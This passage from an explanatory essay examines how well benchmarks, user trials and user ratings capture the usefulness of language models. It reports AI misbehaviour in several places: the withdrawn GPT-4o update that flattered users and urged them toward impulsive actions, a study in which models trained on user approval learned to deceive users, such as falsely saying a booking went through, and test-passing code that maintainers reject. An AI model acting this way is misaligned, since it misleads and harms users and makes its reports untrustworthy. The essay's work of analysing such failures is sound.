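The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker who knows the marking scheme. It doesn't show how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from developers pursuing such scores. Some guessing would presumably remain even if every test changed, since a base model learns from documents whose writers rarely say that they don't know.

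Right-or-wrong marking also gives a model no credit for asking a clarifying question, even when the question helps the user. For example, asking whether "inflation" means rising prices or the expansion of the early universe can save the user from reading the wrong explanation.

Automatic marking can also reject a correct answer because of how it is written. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, took answers that earned full marks on DROP, a reading test, and changed only the spelling or the order of a date, such as "21 April" for "April 21". DROP's exact-match rule accepted only a third of the altered answers. The score on its other measure, which gives partial credit for shared words, fell from 100% to 77%. They used only 12 pairs of answers, so the result shows how this kind of marking can fail, but not how often. In a similar test on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about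 common misconceptions, the altered answers resembled the reference answers less closely, but most verdicts stayed the same.

Some benchmark questions or their answer keys are wrong. Miller and Tang give an error rate of about 6.5% for MMLU as a whole and 57% for its virology section. When leading models score around 90%, errors at that rate could account for much of the remaining difference between their scores.

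### What a ranking leaves out

Turning benchmark scores into a leaderboard ranking loses more information. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) analyses this with an idea from economics. It treats both leaderboards and the practitioners who choose models for products as consumers of models, and compares what each would gain from a given model.

An improvement in accuracy counts on a leaderboard only if it changes the ranking, while a practitioner may benefit from any improvement. In one example, two simple models reach 78% and 81% on a task and a large one reaches 92%. A small, fast model at about 85% might be what many practitioners need, but it would not rank first, so the leaderboard provides no incentive to build it.

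Practitioners also care about things that most leaderboards ignored. A model costs money and energy to run, and it may be too slow for a multiplayer game. It may fail on unfamiliar text or work badly for some groups of people. In 2020 GPT-3 led on several tasks, but it was too large for researchers to fully reproduce and OpenAI restricted access to it, so it was of no use to many practitioners.

No single ranking can satisfy all practitioners because they want different things. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require developers to report figures such as size, speed and energy use, and let visitors set their own weights, which would in effect give each user a separate leaderboard. For a ranking aimed at one type of user, the weights could come from asking what people would pay to cut a delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or from the models people already use, though Ethayarajh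 and Jurafsky warn that people may choose models without complete information.

Their users are practitioners choosing a model, not people talking to one. The criticism readily applies to conversation too, but the remedy applies less well, because visitors can change the weight of a quality only if somebody measured it. If no test recorded whether an explanation suited a novice, changing the weights won't recover that information.

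Benchmark documentation rarely shows which users or settings the scores should represent. Nayeem and Rafiei examined the public documentation of 11 text benchmarks and five collections of images with text. For all 16, a reader could trace where the material came from. All mentioned an intended use or audience, but none supported this with anything a reader could inspect, such as data fields identifying the users or settings. For instance, a medical test might say that its questions came from professional exams without showing which clinics or patients the results apply to.

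### Does the test measure what its name suggests?

A benchmark for "reasoning" has good construct validity if its scores are evidence about reasoning. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, measures school mathematics well. It is weaker evidence about logical reasoning in general, because the problems also test reading and arithmetic, and because models may have seen similar problems in training. Contestants in AIME, an American mathematics competition, can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model can solve problems with larger numbers.

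Both examples come from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Of the articles, 78% defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of them, and human ratings in 13%. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

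The review found that researchers had seldom checked whether a benchmark score supported a claim about usefulness. Only 31% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so newer benchmarks may do better. Exact matching also does not always make a test invalid, since it is a sensible way to grade arithmetic.

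One way to check a benchmark's validity is to see whether another test of the same ability ranks models in the same order. Diddee and colleagues did this with eight mid-sized models, comparing specialised benchmarks with items their tool had found elsewhere for the same purpose. The rankings agreed well for some purposes and reversed for others. Models at the top of a multiple-choice test on Hinduism dropped almost to the bottom when they had to complete passages on the subject. "Solving puzzles" could mean working out the position of coloured objects on a desk or helping a beginner with a crossword, which call for different skills. The individual reversals are not very reliable, because the study compared so few models and some sets of items were small. Still, a user who picked a model for its score on a benchmark whose name matched their need could end up with the wrong model.

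### If scores rise together, do they track general ability?

Defenders of benchmarks reasonably argue that a test can be informative without resembling what users do. Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on many others, so the scores may reflect a general ability that helps with almost any request. Similarly, an employer may learn something from an applicant's grades in subjects the job never uses.

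*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions for treating benchmark scores as measures of an ability. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If every test correlates equally with every other, we can't learn anything specific about reasoning from a "reasoning" score.

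The simplest mathematical version is a latent factor model, in which a hidden quantity explains why the scores move together. With one such quantity, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$, measured from the benchmark's average, is

$$x_{jm}=\lambda_j\theta_m+\varepsilon_{jm}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly benchmark $j$ reflects it, and $\varepsilon_{jm}$ is whatever is specific to that model on that benchmark. Averaging many benchmarks reduces the last term and gives a better estimate of $\theta_m$.

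A benchmark that measures ability accurately can predict usefulness well across all models and still be of limited help to someone choosing between two good ones. As an illustration, suppose a model's usefulness to a certain user is $\theta_m+f_m$, where $\theta_m$ is its ability and $f_m$ is how well its answers fit that user, which is unrelated to ability. Let fit have a standard deviation of 1. If ability has a standard deviation of 3 across all models, the correlation between ability and usefulness is $3/\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\approx0.95$. Among the few leading models the user is choosing between, the standard deviation of ability might be only 0.5. The correlation is then $0.5/\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2}\approx0.45$, and most of the difference in usefulness comes from fit.

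The best evidence that a fixed test can predict which services people prefer on average comes from a benchmark built around users. *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2024) collected 1,846 real uses of language models from 712 people in 23 countries and had GPT-4 judge how well ten services handled them. The scores correlated at 0.95 with people's preferences from real experience and at 0.94 with their choices between pairs of answers.

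But this test began with tasks that users had reported, so its success says little for exams and multiple-choice questions. The ten services may also have differed widely in ability, which would raise the correlation for the reason just given. And the result is about averages, whereas the PRISM participants often disagreed about which model was best. (Whether people prefer what is useful to them is another matter.)

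A high correlation also doesn't show how useful any of the models are. If every model gave novices a technical explanation of inflation, benchmarks could rank the models perfectly and novices would still get nothing from the best one. It seems reasonable to use general scores to rule out weak models, but not to choose among strong ones for a particular purpose.

### Harm that appears later or to someone else

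The analysis so far has judged each answer when the user receives it. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that this is too early. They define utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the system:

$$\mathbf{U}=\mathbf{C}_{\text{after}}-\mathbf{C}_{\text{before}}.$$

$\mathbf{C}$ is a list of measures, such as the quality of someone's decisions or how much they remember, for one user with one goal in one setting. The starting point for comparison can be what the person could do before they used the system, or what they could do without it at the same moment. The choice matters for the student with an essay due tomorrow. A finished essay is a clear gain over working alone tonight, but may leave the student no better at explaining inflation in next month's exam.

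One paper collects 28 cases in which a system looked good on some measure but disappointed in practice, and finds three recurring failures. The first, proxy displacement, happens when people treat something easy to measure as if it were the thing they care about. For example, in one evaluation, about 40% of the completions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, contained a known type of security weakness, which the usual tests of whether code works don't check for.

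Temporal collapse means mistaking a short-term result for a lasting one. Mental health chatbots reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, for example, but reviews found only weak and mixed evidence of benefit at longer follow-up. In distributional concealment, a good average hides a bad result for some group. A US healthcare algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their medical needs. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

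Mondal and Bhardwaj chose these cases because they showed a gap, so we can't use them to estimate how common such gaps are. Several of the systems are not language models, including the healthcare algorithm, a hospital's sepsis alarm and COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend. One case is an inference from memory research that AI-written summaries would probably weaken learning, not a test of an AI system. The cases are more useful as a list of things to check than as a measure of how badly benchmarks perform.

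Better benchmarks would fix only some of the failures in these cases. Mondal and Bhardwaj welcome harder tests and tests that models can't have memorised. But a harder test that uses cost as a proxy for medical need still measures cost, and a test with no second session can't detect a skill that fades. Adding details about the user to each item would deal with part of the problem, as Malaviya and colleagues' experiment suggests, though someone would have to decide which users to include.

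Mondal and Bhardwaj would keep benchmarks for quick, low-stakes comparisons. Where the consequences are serious, they call good benchmark performance necessary but not sufficient evidence of utility. Even "necessary" may be too strong, because InstructGPT's scores on public tests at first fell while raters came to prefer its answers. Their definition of utility requires different evidence, a comparison of what people achieve with and without a model, which trials with users provide.

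## What happens when benchmarked models are used by real people?

People using a capable model often do worse than the model does alone, and in one large medical trial they did no better than people who didn't use one. Users leave out facts the model needs, and they can't always tell which parts of its answer to trust. Most trials of this kind used models that are now obsolete, and later evidence suggests stronger models help people more.

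### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) kept the questions of a standard benchmark and changed only who put them to the model. They took 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and recruited 650 people online for the main study, paying $5 each plus 10 cents per correct answer. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. Some participants tried each of those nine on their own first, while others went straight to the chatbot. All participants had to send at least one message but could otherwise use the chatbot however they liked.

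The researchers also gave every question directly to both models, 50 times each. When the models could answer freely, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama on average. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points among those who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who tried the question before using it. With a gap that small, a company might reasonably choose a cheap model that runs on the user's own device.

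The models' scores alone also predicted poorly which questions people would get right. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and people's accuracy when using that model was about 0.45. It would have been around 0.9 if people's answers had followed the same pattern as the model's. Adding people's accuracy without help raised the correlation to 0.55 for those who tried the question themselves first and 0.63 for the others, which still left most of the variation between questions unexplained.

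A benchmark score in effect measures what happens when a user copies out the question and accepts the model's answer. Only 34% of the conversations that Chang and colleagues studied went like that. (GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the percentages are approximate.) They also looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times but that people using it got wrong. In over 300 such conversations, the model gave the right answer only 36% of the time, no clear answer 43% of the time and a wrong answer 21% of the time. Most of these users had asked a related question instead of the benchmark question, often leaving out information needed to solve the problem.

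People also corrected the models' mistakes. People using Llama were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. With GPT-4o, they were more accurate on only 15% and less accurate on 57%. Llama, the weaker model, made more mistakes for people to catch, which helps explain why the gap between the models shrank.

Overall the chatbots helped. Among people who tried a question first, 54% of wrong answers became right after the chat and 10% of right answers became wrong. If those rates applied to everyone, a person who answers a share $p$ of questions correctly alone would gain

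$$0.54(1-p)-0.10p = 0.54-0.64p.$$

Someone who starts at 30% accuracy would gain about 35 points, someone at 80% would gain about 3, and anyone above 84% would lose accuracy. The real rates surely vary with skill, but the calculation shows how a tool can help beginners a lot and experts very little.

The participants answered somebody else's questions for 10 cents each, so they may have taken less care than people with questions of their own. Every question had one correct answer, so the study measured accuracy and not whether an explanation suited the person reading it.

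### A trial of medical self-assessment

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in the UK decided what to do about an imaginary patient's symptoms. They reported it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, earlier titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms in each scenario.

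The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that can search the internet) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and listed the conditions that had led them to it. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but much of that knowledge never reached the participants' answers.

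| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop between the first two rows happened partly because participants didn't tell the models enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors question patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, but these models didn't do so reliably.

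The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The drop between the last two rows happened after a model had mentioned a relevant condition. Even if every correct final answer came from the chat, participants kept a relevant condition only about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, only slightly better than choosing at random from the model's suggestions.

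The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action. Only 43% of all responses were correct, compared with 56% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Standard tests predicted this poorly. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, to match the conditions in their scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. When a model played the patient in place of the human participants, it did better than they had, and its results were a poor predictor of theirs.

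The participants could tell the chatbot only what was in the scenario, whereas a real patient can check for a rash or say whether the pain is getting worse. Real patients would also be more motivated, though perhaps more frightened. These differences could make real patients do better or worse than the participants did. They don't explain why the chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming conditions, because both groups worked from the same scenarios.

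The age of the models is a bigger limitation, because the participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, said that AI wasn't ready to take on the role of the physician. The trial supports her conclusion for the three models it tested, but it can't show how well people would do with a model released in 2026.

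### Experienced developers at work

Programmers can usually check a model's work better than patients can, but checking takes time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, which the developers had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

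The main outcome was the change in average completion time,

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}}-1.$$

Developers took an estimated 19% longer when they could use AI, after adjustment for task difficulty (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

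Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up the code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. Developers also said the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Symptoms were similarly missing in the medical trial, but here the missing information was spread over a million lines of code and years of experience.

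Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well have saved time. The study had 16 developers, so the size of the effect is also uncertain.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new developers were an estimated 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

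METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. In an invented example, if AI saved 10% of the time on seven tasks and 90% on three others, all equally long, the true saving would be 34%, but a trial without the last three tasks would measure only 10%. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

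In a progress report, METR (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially. That seems right, since the bias mostly hides gains, but the trial can't measure how large they are.

### Code that passes the tests

When METR ran its first trial, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. A program marks each solution by running the project's tests. In practice, a proposed change must also satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project.

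METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 solutions by AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these on this second review, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose solutions the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

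After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were still about 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half the solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and others didn't fix the problem.

The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now superseded. Failures became less serious with some of the later models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing solutions had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only the models that were the best available when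 released.

The study shows that a model can score 60% on a benchmark without a project being able to use 60% of its solutions as they stand. The models might still be capable of acceptable work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review, and METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the remaining faults.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues in a small sample it checked.

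### Tests built from real work

Two benchmarks from 2025 replaced exam questions with work that people do for a living. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, including animations, architectural drawings, games and data analysis. Each comes with a brief, the necessary files and a human professional's finished work. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it is at least as good as the professional's.

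In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, with about 18% of the AI deliverables containing corrupted or unusable files and 36% incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. The original paper's conclusion that AI could do almost none of this work is therefore out of date.

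OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and retail management. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time.

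Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL*, a review of the benchmark, that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025. More recent results mostly compare models with one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives models web access and tools, then calculates ratings from blind comparisons of their work. In June 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.8 first, with a rating of 1890. A buyer can see from that rating which model is ahead, but not how often its work matches a professional's.

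In the same month of 2025, leading AI systems matched professionals on almost half the tasks in GDPval but almost none in the Remote Labor Index, though both are realistic tests. The two studies didn't test exactly the same systems, but the kind of work probably explains most of the difference. GDPval consists largely of well-specified tasks that end in documents, spreadsheets or slides, while the Remote Labor Index consists of complete projects, many of which involve design, video or 3D models. A business would therefore have learned more from the test closer to its own work, such as GDPval for reports or the Remote Labor Index for animations.

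### The grader and the client

These tests come much closer to real use than a multiple-choice exam, but the evaluator still isn't the person who needed the work. Mazeika and colleagues tell evaluators to think like a "reasonable client" so that their personal tastes have less influence. That makes scores more consistent, but it also removes the differences between clients that determine what each one finds useful. For example, evaluators could approve a professional logo that is wrong for the shop that ordered it.

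The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, but nearly every project failed in 2025, and evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex. GDPval's experts agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts reviewed a set of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in about 23% of the ratings.

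Both tests also leave out most of the conversation a job normally involves. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require interaction with the client, such as tutoring, and its researchers asked the freelancers for any missing information before finalising a project. GDPval supplies the full context in the prompt. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse. Real requests are probably often closer to the shortened prompts, because people don't write down what they take for granted.

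METR's maintainer study comes closest to having the actual client judge the work, since maintainers decide what their own projects accept. But they were judging work on old issues, and their decisions had no consequences. A stronger test would record whether the client used the delivered work, how much they had to change and whether they came back.

### What stronger models change

The exact figures from ChatBench, the medical trial and METR's first trial are for models from 2024 and early 2025, so they aren't estimates of how well people do with current models. The reasons for the failures may still apply to newer models, because some depend on what users say and how they check the answers.

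A calculation by Patwardhan and colleagues shows how a better model can turn a loss of time into a gain. Suppose a professional tries the model once, checks the result and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T=M+R+(1-w)H,$$

where $M$ is the model's working time, $R$ is the time to check its work, $H$ is the time to do the task by hand and $w$ is the chance that the model's work is good enough. On GDPval, $H$ averaged 404 minutes and $R$ averaged 109, while the models took only a few minutes. Using the model saves time only if $w$ is greater than $(M+R)/H$, which is about 28%.

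| Model | Chance that its work is good enough | Expected time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 404 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 231 minutes |

The last row assumes that GPT-5.2's work takes as long to produce and check as GPT-5's. The table leaves out the harm from serious mistakes and assumes that failed work is worthless, although a professional could often repair it. But the pattern fits METR's trials, in which developers were slower with early-2025 models and probably faster with later ones. An unreliable model can waste time even if it sometimes does excellent work, because the user has to check everything.

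The formula also assumes that the user can recognise good work. The developers mostly could, but the participants in the medical trial could hardly distinguish relevant conditions from irrelevant ones. A stronger model should help such users by making fewer wrong suggestions, and it could also explain more clearly which possibility matters most.

Missing information is harder to overcome. No model can take account of a stiff neck that the patient hasn't mentioned, or determine from "Explain inflation" whether the user is an economist. A better model can respond to an incomplete description with a question, but an exam score doesn't show whether it will. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether users will benefit or the gap between benchmark scores and users' results will widen.

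The medical trial gives little evidence that users benefit when a model does better on tests. Tested alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 65% of the time and Llama 3 only 49%, but neither model's users did significantly better than the control group. ChatBench is more encouraging. People were more accurate with GPT-4o than with Llama, though the difference was much smaller than the one between the models' own scores.

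People who use AI at work believe it has become more useful. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The increase agrees with the results on realistic tasks, but the amounts are doubtful. In the earlier trial, which was running in March 2025, developers felt faster while they were working more slowly. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave lower estimates in the survey than any other group.

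## Do users' own ratings show what is useful to them?

A rating shows how much a user liked an answer when they rated it. Ratings are often good evidence of usefulness, because users know things that aren't in any answer key, such as why they asked. But many users can't tell whether an answer is right, and most ratings come too early to show whether it helped. Training a model to earn good ratings makes these weaknesses worse, because the model learns to do whatever pleases people, including flattering them.

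### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known ranking based on users' votes comes from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, the site that supplied most of the queries in Malaviya and colleagues' sample. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models chosen by the site. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, calling it a tie or marking both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't influence it.

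The voters wrote the prompts themselves, which gives them a big advantage over the raters who judged InstructGPT. An economist who types "Explain inflation" can vote for the technical answer without anyone having to guess that an economist asked.

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, giving each language model a score $s$. On the site's scale, the probability that model $a$ beats model $b$ is

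$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_a-s_b)/400}}.$$

A 400-point lead means the higher-rated model has odds of about ten to one of winning a vote, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. With a 100-point lead it wins 64% of the time, and with a 20-point lead only 53%. So two models can be several places apart on the leaderboard even though voters choose between them almost evenly.

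A high score shows that voters preferred a model's answers to other models' answers, but not that its answers are good, because adding 500 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. Voters can report that neither answer is good by clicking "both are bad", but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* leaves those votes out of its analysis and counts a tie as half a win for each model. Voters' standards may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that people's standards have risen, in which case a model could get more complaints over time without getting any worse.

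### What a single ranking hides

Suppose half the voters are programmers, who prefer model A to model B 80% of the time, and the other half prefer B 80% of the time. Each model wins half the votes, so they get the same score. Separate leaderboards would put each group's preferred model 241 points ahead. The choice of model matters to both groups, but a visitor who saw only the combined ranking might reasonably conclude that it didn't.

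Researchers can partly check for such differences, because some of the published votes are tagged by language and type of request. But the data don't identify the voters, and one person may have voted many times. Splitting the votes by tag also wouldn't separate a novice from an economist if both asked about inflation in English. PRISM did record who its participants were, and found that rankings depended on who did the rating.

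### Private tests and style

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the ranking also favoured a few large companies. Bradley-Terry scores are reliable only if the comparisons are an unbiased sample and a chain of matches connects every pair of models. The paper found that some companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the results they liked; Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. It also estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%.

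The data are valuable because they show what Arena's visitors ask and which answers they like. In one of the paper's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test resembling the Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%.

In a simulation, choosing the best of ten private versions raised a company's score by about 100 points. If the ten versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would on average be about 1.54 standard deviations too high. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of about 15 points, which would fade as new votes came in. A gain of 100 points would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. With a reasonable number of votes, scores would vary that much only if voters liked some versions much more than others, so new votes wouldn't remove the gain.

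LMArena's reply relied on a similar distinction. It said that it listed scores only for publicly released models, and that new votes would correct a score that started high by luck. It disputed some of the paper's figures, invited every company to submit more models, and denied that it was unfair for some to test more than others. This is a good answer to the complaint about luck but a weaker one to the complaint about access, since a company with 27 attempts can learn much more about voters' tastes than a company with one. The dispute also does not settle whether the version voters like best is the most useful.

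Voters may, for instance, like an answer for its appearance. In August 2024 the site introduced a correction called style control, which adds a term to the ranking formula:

$$\log\frac{P(a\succ b)}{1-P(a\succ b)}=(\theta_a-\theta_b)+\gamma\,(z_a-z_b).$$

Here $z$ measures an answer's style, including its length and its use of headings, bold text and lists, $\gamma$ is how much voters favour that style, and $\theta$ is the model's score adjusted for style. When the site applied this adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

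Style control makes it harder to climb the leaderboard by writing longer answers, but it adjusts for padding and useful length alike. A novice may need the extra paragraph that explains a price index. If longer answers win partly because they explain more, the correction removes some of the credit for usefulness along with the bias. It also estimates one $\gamma$ for all voters, though they differ in whether they like lists.

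### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

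OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes, including one to the model's memory of users, may also have contributed.

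A small example shows how changes that look harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose the total reward is $q+wt$, where $q$ comes from the main signal, $t$ from users' thumbs, and $w$ is the weight on the thumbs. An honest answer has $q=0.8$ and $t=0.5$, while a flattering one has $q=0.6$ and $t=0.9$. The flattering answer gets the higher reward only when

$$0.6+0.9w>0.8+0.5w,$$

which means when $w$ is above 0.5. Two changes that each raised the weight from 0.2 to 0.4 would pass separate tests. Together they would raise it to 0.6, and training would start to favour flattery. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't publish its weights.)

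The update did well in OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The A/B test was meant to check the training, but it measured some of the same approval that the training had rewarded, so it was unlikely to show that users were approving of the wrong thing.

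The warning came from staff who spent time talking to the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the testers explicitly reported it, and the launch process included no test for it. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions should outweigh good results on everything it had measured. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

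The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users control more of ChatGPT's behaviour. In its later account, OpenAI said it would also change how it approves launches. It would test for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, improve its standard tests, and announce even small updates with their known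 limitations.

OpenAI kept listening to users despite these changes. Their feedback after the launch helped it recognise the problem within days. The mistake was to treat an average of clicks as enough to decide whether the model was good for people.

Sycophancy has continued since that update, and it isn't limited to OpenAI's models. A 2026 Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the programmer Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, both much higher than for other subjects. On these subjects, a user may badly want agreement, and nobody can look up the right answer.

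### Training a model to please susceptible users

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train models directly on the approval of simulated users, in settings such as therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users for better feedback. In the booking setting, a model could please a user by saying that a booking had gone through when it hadn't.

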